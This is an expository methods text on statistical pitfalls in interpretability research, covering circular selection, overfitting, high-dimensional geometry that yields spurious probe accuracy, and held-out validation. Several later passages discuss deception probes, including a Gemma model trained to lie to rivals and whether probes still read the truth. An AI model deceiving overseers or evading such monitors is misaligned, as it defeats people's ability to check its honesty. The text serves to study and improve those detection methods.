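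Measures also differ in the claims they can support, even when nobody has picked among them to get a preferred result. Probes cannot show that a model uses the information they detect, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that interventions have limits too. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses requests, a researcher can claim that effect for the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism.

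### Four other errors

A study can go wrong in ways that resemble circularity but need different remedies.

A model that is too flexible overfits by adapting to random variation in its data, even when no one has chosen among concepts or layers. Steele and Werndl fit two formulas to the same six data points, one with two input variables and one with a single input. The two-input formula fits slightly better, with an average squared error of 84.8 against 86.3. But when they leave out each point in turn and predict it from the other five, the two-input formula misses by 19.0 on average and the one-input formula by 13.8. Testing on data left out of the fitting reveals this error, but it does not reveal a circular selection that already used those data, as the 2009 demonstration with random numbers showed.

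The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance. Mayo imagines a study that compares breast-fed and non-breast-fed adolescents on 20 factors, such as diabetes and heart disease, and reports only the smallest p-value, about 0.05. If none of the factors differs, the chance of getting at least one p-value that small is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A stricter threshold corrects for this when the claim is that a difference exists, but, as with the brain scans, it doesn't correct an estimate of the difference's size.

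Confounding can remain after both remedies. Joshi and colleagues describe data in which sentiment and topic always change together. A direction learned from such data doesn't isolate either one, yet it will perform well on new examples from the same source, however many are tested. This success is evidence that the groups differ in some way, but the researcher has mislabeled the difference. Only examples in which one property changes without the other can help separate the two.

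Non-identifiability limits what the available observations can settle, however many there are. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, a model's outputs do not determine the angle between two concept directions in the unembedding space, so the outputs have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between descriptions that differ only in that angle. This ratio arises without any selection, so a ratio of 1 is a sign of circularity only if the result would have been informative without the selection.

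### The dispute over using data twice

Philosophers of science argued about the double use of data long before brain scanners existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held in the nineteenth century that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising fact cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought that such predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". Howson's *Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1989) illustrates the problem with an example from Carl Hempel. Johann Balmer built a formula from measured wavelengths of light from hydrogen, and it also yielded other wavelengths he did not know about. The question is whether those other wavelengths would have supported the formula just as strongly if Balmer had used them to build it.

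John Worrall argues that data used to fix something a theory left open do not support the theory itself. For example, the wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate the wavelength from the bright and dark fringes in an experiment, and the completed theory then fits the fringes. In Worrall's view, the fringes support this version of the wave theory over versions with another wavelength, but they do not support the wave theory itself. Evidence that was not used to fix the wavelength is *use-novel*, and it can support both the specific version and the general theory. Worrall makes the same point about a creationist who adds the fossils to the creation story. The fossils give someone who already accepts some version of the story a good reason to prefer this one, but they give no reason to accept the creation story in the first place.

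This distinction fits concept directions closely. The general theory is that the network represents sentiment along some direction, but it doesn't specify which one (in GPT-2 small, a direction is a list of 768 numbers). The contrast set supports one direction over others, assuming that one exists. Sentences not used to compute the direction can support that assumption.

Mayo thinks the rule against double use is too blunt and that tests should be judged by their severity. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the data and would very probably have fitted them less well if it were false. Double use often ruins severity, but not always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a teacher who computes a class's average test score from the students' results. The teacher bases the claim about the average on those scores, yet it could hardly have fitted them if it were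 false. Searching for a fit can also be reliable when false matches are rare, as in searching a DNA database for a match with a criminal, but the search through 20 health factors is unreliable because false findings are common.

By this standard, one contrast set can test some hypotheses severely and others hardly at all. The claim that the average activations of these sentences differ by v is practically certain, like a class average, because v is calculated from those same sentences. The claim that positive and negative sentences in general differ along v goes beyond the sample. How severely the contrast set tests it depends on how easily the procedure would have produced an equally good fit if the claim were false.

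Hitchcock and Sober criticised Mayo's criterion, arguing that it gives the right answer about Marsha's desk only on a reading that also lets the hunt for significance pass. Mayo replied that they had left out the construction rule, the part of the procedure that distinguishes the two cases. *Use-Novelty, Severity, and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives* argues that her example of confidence intervals, which she approves of, parallels in severity a practice she condemns as "gellerization". It also argues that severity matches intuitions about good tests no better than use-novelty does.

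Bayesians, who treat evidence as whatever changes the probability of a hypothesis, tend to reject the rule. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, reports Howson's view that evidence confirms a theory equally well whether or not a scientist used it to construct the theory. One of Howson's counterexamples is an urn with unknown numbers of black and white tickets. Someone draws many tickets, replacing each one, and proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The draws suggested this hypothesis and also support it very well. The example assumes an accepted model of how the draws work, so in Worrall's terms the draws support one value, given the model. Howson also explains the intuition against double use. A theory that needed the data to fix a quantity makes a more specific claim than its general form, so it was less probable to begin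 with.

Steele and Werndl compare several accounts of evidence and find that none fully supports Worrall's position. On the Bayesian account, the same data can fix a theory's unknown constants and raise the theory's probability. Worrall's clean division between fitting and testing appears in special cases. In one of their examples, two rival formulas without random error each have three unknown constants. Three data points fix the constants of both formulas and, given suitably equal starting probabilities, favour neither. The fourth point fits one formula exactly and refutes the other. With random error, no data point settles a constant for good, and fitting and testing happen together. Steele and Werndl also credit Gerhard Schurz with explaining Worrall's best examples, which all involve theories that could be fitted equally well to any possible data and so gain no support from fitting the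 data actually observed.

In one case, climate scientists used a single set of humidity records to estimate how strongly humidity had responded to human and natural influences. The interval for the human contribution excluded zero, so the same records were also evidence against the model with no human contribution. Standard hypothesis testing allows the records to be used for both purposes because the test is calibrated to account for the estimation.

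Hitchcock and Sober argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that building a theory to fit the data is a problem only when the method used to build it does not guard against overfitting. They imagine Penny Predictor, who builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who has all the data from the start. If both arrive at the same theory, Penny's success gives no extra reason to believe it. If nobody knows what the theories are or how they were built, her success is a reason to trust her theory more than Annie's, because someone who had overfitted would probably have predicted badly.

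One safeguard is the Akaike information criterion, which scores a formula by its fit to all the data and adds a penalty for each adjustable quantity. Lower scores are better. On Steele and Werndl's six points, the smaller formula scores 4.31 and the larger one 5.14. The smaller formula also does better in the test with left-out points, but the criterion gives this result without setting any data aside.

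### Where the dispute changes the verdict

The philosophers would agree that a list of concepts that all exceed 90% accuracy does not support the general claim. The accuracy figures were used to choose the concepts, so they are not use-novel. The procedure would have produced the same report if the general claim were false, so the test is not severe and the Bayesian's likelihood ratio is 1. The philosophers would also agree that success on new sentences supports a direction that was fixed beforehand.

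The accounts differ on whether a researcher can pick one concept and one layer in advance, then use every example both to compute a direction and to test whether the groups differ. Hotelling's T² test, a standard method from 1931, is a legitimate way to do this when its assumptions hold. It finds the direction that best separates the two groups and compares the separation with what the best direction would achieve by chance. It needs more examples than the activation has coordinates, which means at least 770 for GPT-2 small. Mayo, or Steele and Werndl, could accept a positive result as evidence that the groups differ. Under a strict reading of Worrall's rule, it would not count as evidence, though Worrall confines his account to theories without a random element, and this hypothesis has one. The error-based view seems right in this case because the test has a known, low chance of finding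 a difference where there is none.

Bayesians and Mayo would treat a search through layers in fairly similar ways. Suppose a paper prints all 32 scores, and layer 20 has the highest, at 60 out of 100. A Bayesian can ignore the search when comparing an accuracy of 60% with one of 50% at that layer, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5. But if nothing pointed to layer 20 beforehand, the Bayesian has to divide the initial probability among 32 layers. Starting from even odds that exactly one layer has an accuracy of 60%, the odds that it is layer 20, against there being no such layer, are 7.5/32, or about 0.23. Mayo would account for the search by adjusting the error rate. If the paper prints only the best score, the Bayesian also has to consider the reporting rule, because it affects the probability of what the reader sees.

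The real disagreement is over whether it matters how a researcher decides to stop collecting examples. A researcher might test a direction on ten sentences, then twenty, then thirty, and stop as soon as the result is statistically significant. Mayo's essay quotes the Bayesians Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who accept that a researcher who keeps testing this way will eventually reject any exact null hypothesis, even a true one. But they hold that the data mean the same as if the researcher had planned that number of sentences from the start. Mayo holds that the stopping rule changes the evidence, because it changes how often the procedure finds an effect that isn't there. If a paper states its stopping rule, readers on either side can judge the result for themselves.

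Preregistration can make such rules visible, though Rubin (2025) argues that it does not always help others judge how severe a test was. Fitting a hypothesis to existing data may even have an advantage. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, Dellsén (2025) argues that scientists are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated data that a hypothesis was later fitted to than data that it predicted. The point has some force for contrast sets, which researchers often write themselves after choosing the concept and could word to suit the direction. They could not have done this with film reviews that someone else collected years earlier.

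## Linear structure that high dimension produces without any concept

Choosing the best of 32 layers can add several points to a probe's accuracy. The number of dimensions can have a much larger effect, even if the researcher fits only one direction at one layer. Suppose the network does not represent the concept, so the activations of both groups come from the same distribution. Suppose also, for now, that this distribution is an isotropic Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction. The examples use d = 4096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B.

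### A plane can separate almost any labels

A linear probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights in w and a constant b. It separates a set of examples perfectly if wᵀh + b equals +1 for every example h with the concept and −1 for every example without it. For d + 1 examples, this gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. These equations have a solution for every possible labelling if the examples are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). Random points meet this condition with probability 1. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can therefore perfectly separate 4,097 random examples labelled by coin toss.

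In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out what happens with more examples. The number of labellings of p points that a plane can separate is

C(p, N) = 2 × [C(p−1 choose 0) + C(p−1 choose 1) + … + C(p−1 choose N−1)],

where each bracketed term is a binomial coefficient and N is d for a plane through the origin or d + 1 for a plane with an offset. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this by adding one point at a time. If a plane that separates the existing points can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so

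C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1).

For four points on a sheet of paper, N is 3 and the formula gives 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

In 4096 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate the two classes under every labelling of up to 4,097 points, 98.5% of labellings of 8,000 points, exactly half at 8,194 and 1.2% at 8,400. A contrast set of 200 sentences is far smaller than 4,097, so a hyperplane exists for each of its 2²⁰⁰ labellings. Perfect accuracy on the sentences used for fitting is therefore equally likely whether or not the network represents the concept.

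### The gap between two averages of noise

The difference of means is a much less flexible formula than a probe, but it also separates noise. With n examples per class, each coordinate of μ₊ − μ₋ has variance 2/n, so the squared length of the whole vector averages 2d/n. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, show that when one projects the examples onto this direction, the gap between the two projected averages equals the vector's length. The spread within each class along the direction is still about 1, so the gap in standard deviations is roughly

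√(2d/n).

For d = 4096 and n = 100, the averages are 9.05 standard deviations apart, so a threshold halfway between them would misclassify about three examples in a million.

In any single coordinate, the two averages typically differ by only 0.14 standard deviations. But the difference of means gives each coordinate a weight with the same sign as its chance difference, so the 4,096 small differences add up instead of cancelling. New examples have noise unrelated to those signs, so their expected gap is 0 and their expected accuracy is 50%.

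Wei and colleagues drew two samples of 50 points from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution and projected them onto a direction fitted by a linear classifier. The projected samples formed two well-separated clusters. Adding more examples shrinks the gap slowly. In 4,096 dimensions, it is still 2.9 standard deviations with 1,000 examples per class and 0.9 with 10,000.

### Random directions are nearly at right angles

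The cosine of the angle between two random directions is easy to work out. Rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second direction, scaled to length one. Its d squared coordinates sum to 1 and are all alike on average, so each averages 1/d, and the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation

1/√d.

In 4096 dimensions this is 0.016, and 99.7% of random pairs are within 2.7 degrees of a right angle.

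A study that compares many directions will also find some unusually close pairs by chance. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) derive the distribution of the largest cosine among n random directions. For large d and moderate n, d times the square of this cosine is typically within a few units of 4 log n − log log n. Five hundred directions form 124,750 pairs, and the largest cosine among them is typically about 0.07 in 4096 dimensions and 0.10 in 2048. Even the closest pair is therefore typically about 86 degrees apart in 4096 dimensions.

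Researchers use these figures as thresholds. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three standard deviations as its threshold for significance, a cosine of 0.108 in 768 dimensions. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) computed directions for the same concepts from 100 pairs of texts and 100 pairs of images. They counted a cosine as above baseline if it exceeded 2/√d.

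### Random points are outside each other's hulls

The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The hull of three points is usually a triangle, and the hull of four is usually a tetrahedron. In a d-dimensional space, k points in general position form a simplex with k corners, as long as k is at most d + 1. Five category vectors in a 4096-dimensional space will therefore usually form a simplex, whatever the categories are.

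A new random point will almost never land inside the convex hull of five others, because the hull is four-dimensional and has no volume in a larger space. In 4096 dimensions, the new point is typically 70 units from the nearest part of the hull. Random points in that space lie about 64 units from the centre, but the average of five lies only 29 units out, because averaging cancels much of their length.

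Adding more corners to a convex hull does little to help it contain a new point in high dimension. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the dimension d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N others tends to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d and to 1 if N is above it. For d = 4096, the threshold is about 10⁶¹³ points.

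Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They kept only some of the 512 coordinates in a trained image network's internal representations. With 10 coordinates, 90% of the ImageNet test pictures fell inside the convex hull of a million training pictures. The share dropped to 26% with 20 coordinates and 1% with 30.

### Effective dimension

Real activations are far from isotropic, because some directions have much more variance than others. The participation ratio summarises how unevenly the variance is spread. Write λ₁, …, λ_d for the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal axes. Then

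PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, describes the participation ratio as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the spectrum. It equals d, the total number of dimensions, if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. In models of width 768, Oskin measured a participation ratio of roughly ten in the middle layers and seventy or more at the last layer.

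Larger models can also have low effective dimension. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts with one-word answers, the part of the activation most closely tied to the predicted token had a single-digit effective dimension, regardless of the model's width. In the low-variance remainder, there were between 28 and 64 leading dimensions, depending on the model and the prompts. The prompts determine what variation there is to measure, and the number of activations also limits the result, since a participation ratio computed from m activations cannot exceed m − 1.

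Other measures give very different results. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used an entropy-based measure and found that activations of the kind discussed here, in Llama-3.1-8B and other models, fill about 90% of the available dimensions. The two findings are compatible. Suppose one coordinate out of 4,096 has half the total variance and the others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is 4, while the entropy measure gives about 3,900.

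Some models do have such coordinates. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components account for 50 to 90% of the variance, while models such as Llama-3-8B need hundreds. Qwen's largest activations reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama.

### How a small effective dimension changes the figures

The participation ratio replaces d in the formulas for gaps and angles. With unequal variances, the squared distance between two averages of noise is about 2(Σλ)/n. The difference of means tends to lean towards high-variance axes, where the classes also spread out more, and the variance within a class along it is about Σλ²/Σλ. Dividing the first by the second and taking the square root gives a gap of

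√(2·PR/n)

standard deviations. By similar algebra, the cosine between two independent noise directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√PR.

Separability and convex hulls depend on how many dimensions the data span, even if the data vary only slightly along some of them, and not on the participation ratio. Stretching the space unevenly can change the participation ratio, but it moves the points, planes and hulls together, so a labelling that a plane could separate before the stretch remains separable after it. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's theorem to data that do not fill the space. If the examples span only s dimensions but are otherwise in general position, s replaces N in the count. Balestriero and colleagues likewise found that the relevant dimension for hulls is that of the smallest flat subspace containing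 the data. A one-dimensional curve that winds through every dimension therefore behaves like data that fill the space.

The table compares isotropic activations with two cases in which the participation ratio is 50, a value within Guda's range.

| Result from pure noise | 4,096 equal dimensions | 4,096 unequal dimensions, PR = 50 | Only 50 dimensions, all equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labellings of 200 examples that a plane can separate | 100% | 100% | less than 1 in a trillion |
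| Gap between averages on fitted data, 100 examples per class | 9.1 SD | 1.0 SD | 1.0 SD |
| Standard deviation of a cosine | 0.016 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Points needed for a hull to contain a typical new point | 10⁶¹³ | 10⁶¹³ | 670,000 |

The middle column is the most realistic, since Wang and colleagues found that activations are close to full rank. In that column, the difference of means classifies its own training examples with about 69% accuracy instead of nearly 100%. An unregularised probe still reaches 100%, because it can put very large weights on directions with hardly any variance. A regularised probe may not reach 100%, because regularisation penalises large weights.

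Angles change the most. With 50 equally active dimensions, the largest cosine among 500 random directions is about 0.57, not 0.07. The threshold of 2/√d is 0.031 in 4096 dimensions, and isotropic noise would exceed it about 2% of the time. If the noise in the directions had a participation ratio of 50, it would exceed the threshold 41% of the time. For Zeng and colleagues, the relevant participation ratio is that of the differences within pairs, because whatever both members share cancels out. Their main evidence, which doesn't depend on angles, is that images changed as predicted when they added text-derived directions to a model's activations during generation.

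A further problem is that cosines between raw activations don't average zero. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine between any two tokens. If activations have a shared mean μ and total variance Σλ, their typical cosine is about ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + Σλ), which is 0.5 when ‖μ‖² equals Σλ. A difference of means removes μ, so this problem affects comparisons between activations more than comparisons between concept directions.

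### Which results need a baseline

Simple baselines are enough for results on new examples that nobody has used for selection. A researcher can compare the accuracy with 50% (for balanced classes) and the gap with zero.

Accuracy or separation on the fitted examples needs a baseline, and one way to get it is to refit the probe on shuffled labels, as Wei and colleagues propose. Perfect separation is informative without a baseline only when there are far more than 2(d + 1) examples, where d is the number of dimensions. If a probe perfectly separated 20,000 examples in 4096 dimensions, that would be strong evidence that the labels were not arbitrary.

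A right angle between two concept directions is weak evidence that the network represents the concepts separately, because unrelated directions in high dimension are nearly perpendicular. Oskin trained two models from different random seeds, aligned them by their outputs, and found that their internal frames for concepts were about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated frames would be. A large cosine is more informative if the two directions come from separate examples. If two concepts share neutral examples, the noise in the neutral average enters both directions. With equal group sizes, this noise alone produces an expected cosine of about 0.5.

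Two formulas for finding a direction will agree even more closely when applied to the same examples. With 55 examples of isotropic noise in 768 dimensions, the maximum-margin direction and the difference of means have a cosine of about 0.96. The cosine of 0.991 for sentiment in GPT-2 small is therefore less impressive than it looks, although noise with uneven variance would give a cosine lower than 0.96.

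Random baselines for angles should have the same covariance as the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares pairs of weight matrices with a similarity score that averages 0.143 for unrelated random matrices. Uneven data can make unrelated matrices overlap more, so for a version of the score that accounts for the activations, the paper multiplies the random matrices by the activations' measured spread before comparing them.

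A handful of arbitrary categories would also produce simplices and points outside hulls, so these results always need to be compared with a baseline. This is the main issue in a dispute over how language models arrange categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

A fitted direction can easily outperform random ones. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), removing the concept direction from the activations reduced the separation between classes by 66.3% on average, and the median effect was 2,552 times that of removing a random direction. In d dimensions, a random direction has an expected squared overlap of only 1/d with any fixed direction, so, as the paper acknowledges, this baseline measures dimensionality rather than concept structure. A direction fitted to meaningless labels would also beat random directions by a wide margin on the examples used to fit it.

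## What held-out data can and cannot rule out

A probe can separate 200 sentences in 4,096 dimensions however someone labels them, but if the labels are arbitrary, it will get only about half of new sentences right. Researchers therefore usually answer a charge of circularity with held-out data. The strength of this answer depends on what the new sentences share with the old ones.

### What is new about the test set

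Suppose a dataset has 1,000 sentences, made by putting each of 50 adjectives into each of 20 templates. If a researcher sets aside 200 sentences at random as a test set, every adjective in it will almost certainly also appear in the training set, because the chance that all 20 sentences with any one adjective land in the test set is below one in a trillion. A probe that had only learned which of the 50 adjectives are positive would therefore pass the test. To rule that out, the researcher has to hold out whole adjectives.

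Holding out whole adjectives makes the test set smaller than it looks. Ten adjectives still give 200 sentences, but if the probe's success depends only on the adjective, those sentences amount to ten independent observations. The standard error of an accuracy of 80% is then about 13 percentage points, rather than the 3 points expected from 200 independent sentences.

The same reasoning applies to templates, to the people or models that wrote the examples, and to whole languages or subjects.

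| What is new in the test set | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | The direction fits accidents of the fitted sentences | It tracks particular words |
| Words | It tracks particular words | It works only in one sentence frame |
| Templates | It works only in one sentence frame | It tracks a habit of whoever wrote the examples |
| Datasets or generators | It tracks one writer's or one model's habits | It tracks something peculiar to one language or subject |
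| Languages or domains | It tracks something peculiar to one language or subject | It tracks a property that accompanies the concept everywhere tested |

A test further down the table does not necessarily include the ones above it. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for lies, fitted to a small language model's honest and dishonest answers about 12 facts in one of three subjects (geography, science and history) and tested on the other two. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 on every new subject. But all the answers followed one template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template's surface structure.

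When held-out data differs from the original data in several ways at once, a drop in performance does not show which differences caused it. In the sentiment study, the direction worked much better on template sentences with unseen adjectives than on real film reviews, which had new words, sentence structures and authors.

### Repeating the selection inside each fold

In five-fold cross-validation, each fifth of the examples serves once as the test set for a probe fitted to the rest. If a researcher does this at every layer and reports the highest average accuracy, that figure tends to be too high, because the researcher has used all the examples to choose the layer. This happens even though no probe is tested on examples it was fitted to. With 100 examples and 32 independent layers that carry no information about the concept, the reported accuracy would still be about 60%.

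Nested cross-validation avoids this by putting the choice inside the loop:

1. Set aside one of the five parts.
2. Using only the other four, run a separate cross-validation for every layer, type of probe and setting, and choose the best combination.
3. Refit that combination to all four parts and score it once on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the five parts and average the scores.

The expected result for the uninformative network is now 50%. The procedure may choose layer 12 in one round and layer 15 in another, so the average describes the whole procedure rather than any single layer. With plenty of data, researchers can instead choose the layer on a fixed validation set and score it on a separate test set.

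Every choice that depends on the results should be made inside the cross-validation loop, including which token to read, which sentences to discard as ambiguous and which concepts to keep. The mistake in the 2009 brain-scan demonstration was selecting voxels before splitting the data.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) followed this rule for layers in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They sampled up to 32 different answers to each quiz question and trained probes to detect whether an answer was correct. They split the data by question to keep near-identical answers on the same side of the split. They then chose a layer on 2,000 validation questions and used it for every test. AUROC for their three models was 0.81, 0.76 and 0.79 on the validation questions and 0.76, 0.69 and 0.73 on the test questions. Layer selection may explain some of the gap, but the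 test sets also had at most one right and one wrong answer per question, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

Selection was less strict in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, including Kriegeskorte, who led the 2009 work on circular analysis. They tested whether probes fitted to one type of truth, such as facts about the world, work on others, such as facts about fictional characters. They chose the layer and the type of probe that transferred best between these datasets, then reported transfer between the same datasets. Cross-validation kept each probe's fitting and test examples apart but did not cover these choices. The bias is probably small, because they compared only every fifth layer of their main model and the differences they report are large. Still, the tuning favoured the truth types on which transfer succeeded over the kinds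 of lying on which it failed.

Choosing among many finished probes raises the same problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes. Picking one probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by 0.032. Picking the best probe for each kind after seeing the results improved it by 0.108, which the paper presents as a ceiling. Some of the extra gain must be luck, although probes matched to a known type of deception also often beat the baseline on synthetic data.

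### Two methods fitted to the same examples

If a researcher fits a difference of means and a probe to the same examples, some of the agreement between their directions is guaranteed, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

Write Δ for the difference of means, so that the discriminant direction is Σ⁻¹Δ. Along the principal axes of the data, let δᵢ be the entries of Δ and λᵢ the variances. The inner product of the two directions is

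ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = δ₁²/λ₁ + δ₂²/λ₂ + … + δ_d²/λ_d.

No term can be negative, so the sum is positive whenever the averages differ, even if a coin toss assigned the labels. For a probe with any weights w, wᵀΔ is the gap between the two groups' average scores, which must also be positive if the probe separates its own training examples.

The guaranteed agreement can be large. Under random labels, δᵢ² is on average proportional to λᵢ. Treating Σ as known, the cosine between the two directions in a high-dimensional space is then close to

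√(harmonic mean of the λᵢ / arithmetic mean of the λᵢ).

If all the variances are equal, the cosine is 1. If half are 1 and half are 9, their harmonic mean is 1.8 and their arithmetic mean is 5, and the cosine is 0.6. If half are 1 and half are 100, the cosine is 0.2.

Computing the two directions from separate examples removes the guarantee. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences of means in two independent halves of the data. If the groups do not truly differ, the sign of each entry in Δ₁ is unrelated to its sign in Δ₂, so Δ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ₂ averages zero. If they do differ, its average is positive.

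Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) used this remedy in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They had derived, under certain assumptions, that a language model's activations are approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of underlying concepts, so each concept's difference direction should match the weights of its own probe and not those of other concepts' probes. They tested this on 27 concepts, such as male/female and English/French, by multiplying a matrix of directions by a matrix of probe weights. The product should be a 27-by-27 table with values near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere.

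In the first version of the test, Liu and colleagues used the same word pairs to compute the directions and to train the probes. They acknowledge in an appendix that this could have inflated the diagonal, so they repeated the test with half of the pairs for the directions and the other half for the probes. For a null baseline, they trained probes on randomly permuted labels. They report, in plots without summary numbers, that the diagonal alignment survived the split and exceeded the null. It also held across different random splits in Pythia and Llama-2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

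This answers the objection about reused examples, but it doesn't show that the directions represent the named concepts, because both halves came from the same word lists. If the male words on a list were also more common than the female ones, both halves would contain that difference, and the two methods would agree on it.

### Properties that pass the test along with the concept

If another property accompanies the concept in 95% of examples, a probe that tracks only that property will score 95% on held-out data from the same source. In a test set of 100, only about five examples can expose the error, and none can if the two properties always occur together.

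Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, deliberately built such a case. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe fitted to ally trials could be tracking either one, and no number of held-out ally trials can show which. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

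In a Gemma-2-9B model trained to deceive rivals, probes fitted to ally trials scored an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials at the final layer, ranking almost every pair of trials the wrong way round. Probes fitted to ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. The bit was therefore still linearly readable, and the low score does not show that training had taught the model to hide the truth. The jointly fitted probes also had about twice as many training examples, however, and they may have picked up a copy of the bit from the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes that had both classified held-out ally trials perfectly scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

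Natural data can cause a similar problem. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 pictures that it wrongly classified as containing the object. They trained a second probe to recognise these false positives. The second probe's training pictures did not contain the object, yet it identified the object in held-out pictures with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. The two probes' directions had a mean cosine of 0.62.

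Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations, such as the pasture around a horse. But part of the similarity between their two probes follows from the study's design. They chose the false positives because those pictures scored high on the first probe, which shifts the pictures' average along that probe's direction. The second probe would therefore resemble the first to some extent even if the first measured only horses.

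Their other test avoids this problem. They replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones, and the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. The difference of means, which Pahde and colleagues had found closer to the true shift, did no better, falling from 80% to 54%. A difference of means includes whatever usually accompanies the object, and a few counterexamples barely change an average. Probes trained with outlines showing where the object was fell only from 63% to 59%. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may account for some of the losses, but the ordinary probes' held-out accuracy had clearly depended heavily on the backgrounds.

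With text data, researchers can measure how well the wording alone predicts a concept. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 94 to 98% accurate, while a classifier that used only counts of words and letter sequences was 92 to 98% accurate. Two language models had written the conversations while playing users with the chosen attributes, so the attributes were visible in the text. The probes' accuracy therefore cannot show whether Llama-2-Chat forms a model of its user.

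Garg also fitted the wording classifier to conversations by one of the models, GPT-3.5, and tested it on those by the other, Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy fell to between 76 and 90%, which Garg attributes partly to the writing model's style. Classifiers fitted and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations alone are a fairer baseline. Compared with these, the classifiers fitted to GPT-3.5's conversations were 7 points less accurate for socioeconomic status, 5 for age and 1 for gender.

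### Truth probes on new datasets

Researchers have tested transfer most thoroughly for truth, and the results differ widely. Garg's analysis supports one of the successes that Marks and Tegmark reported. They fitted truth directions to statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, such as "fifty-one is larger than forty-two", then tested them on Spanish–English translations. The directions were 97% accurate, while a classifier using only the wording was at chance (49%), so shared wording cannot explain the success.

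Fitting to both "larger" and "smaller" statements was essential. If every statement uses "larger", a statement is true exactly when the first number is larger, so a direction can track the order of the numbers instead of truth. When Marks and Tegmark fitted directions to the "larger" statements alone and tested them on the "smaller" ones, accuracy was 7% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter version. With "smaller" statements added to the fitting data, the order of the numbers no longer predicts whether a statement is true.

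The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes in Llama-3.1-8B to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same form. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes fitted the same way in the middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated statements. A researcher who chose the layer by held-out accuracy on affirmative statements would have had no reason to avoid layer 4.

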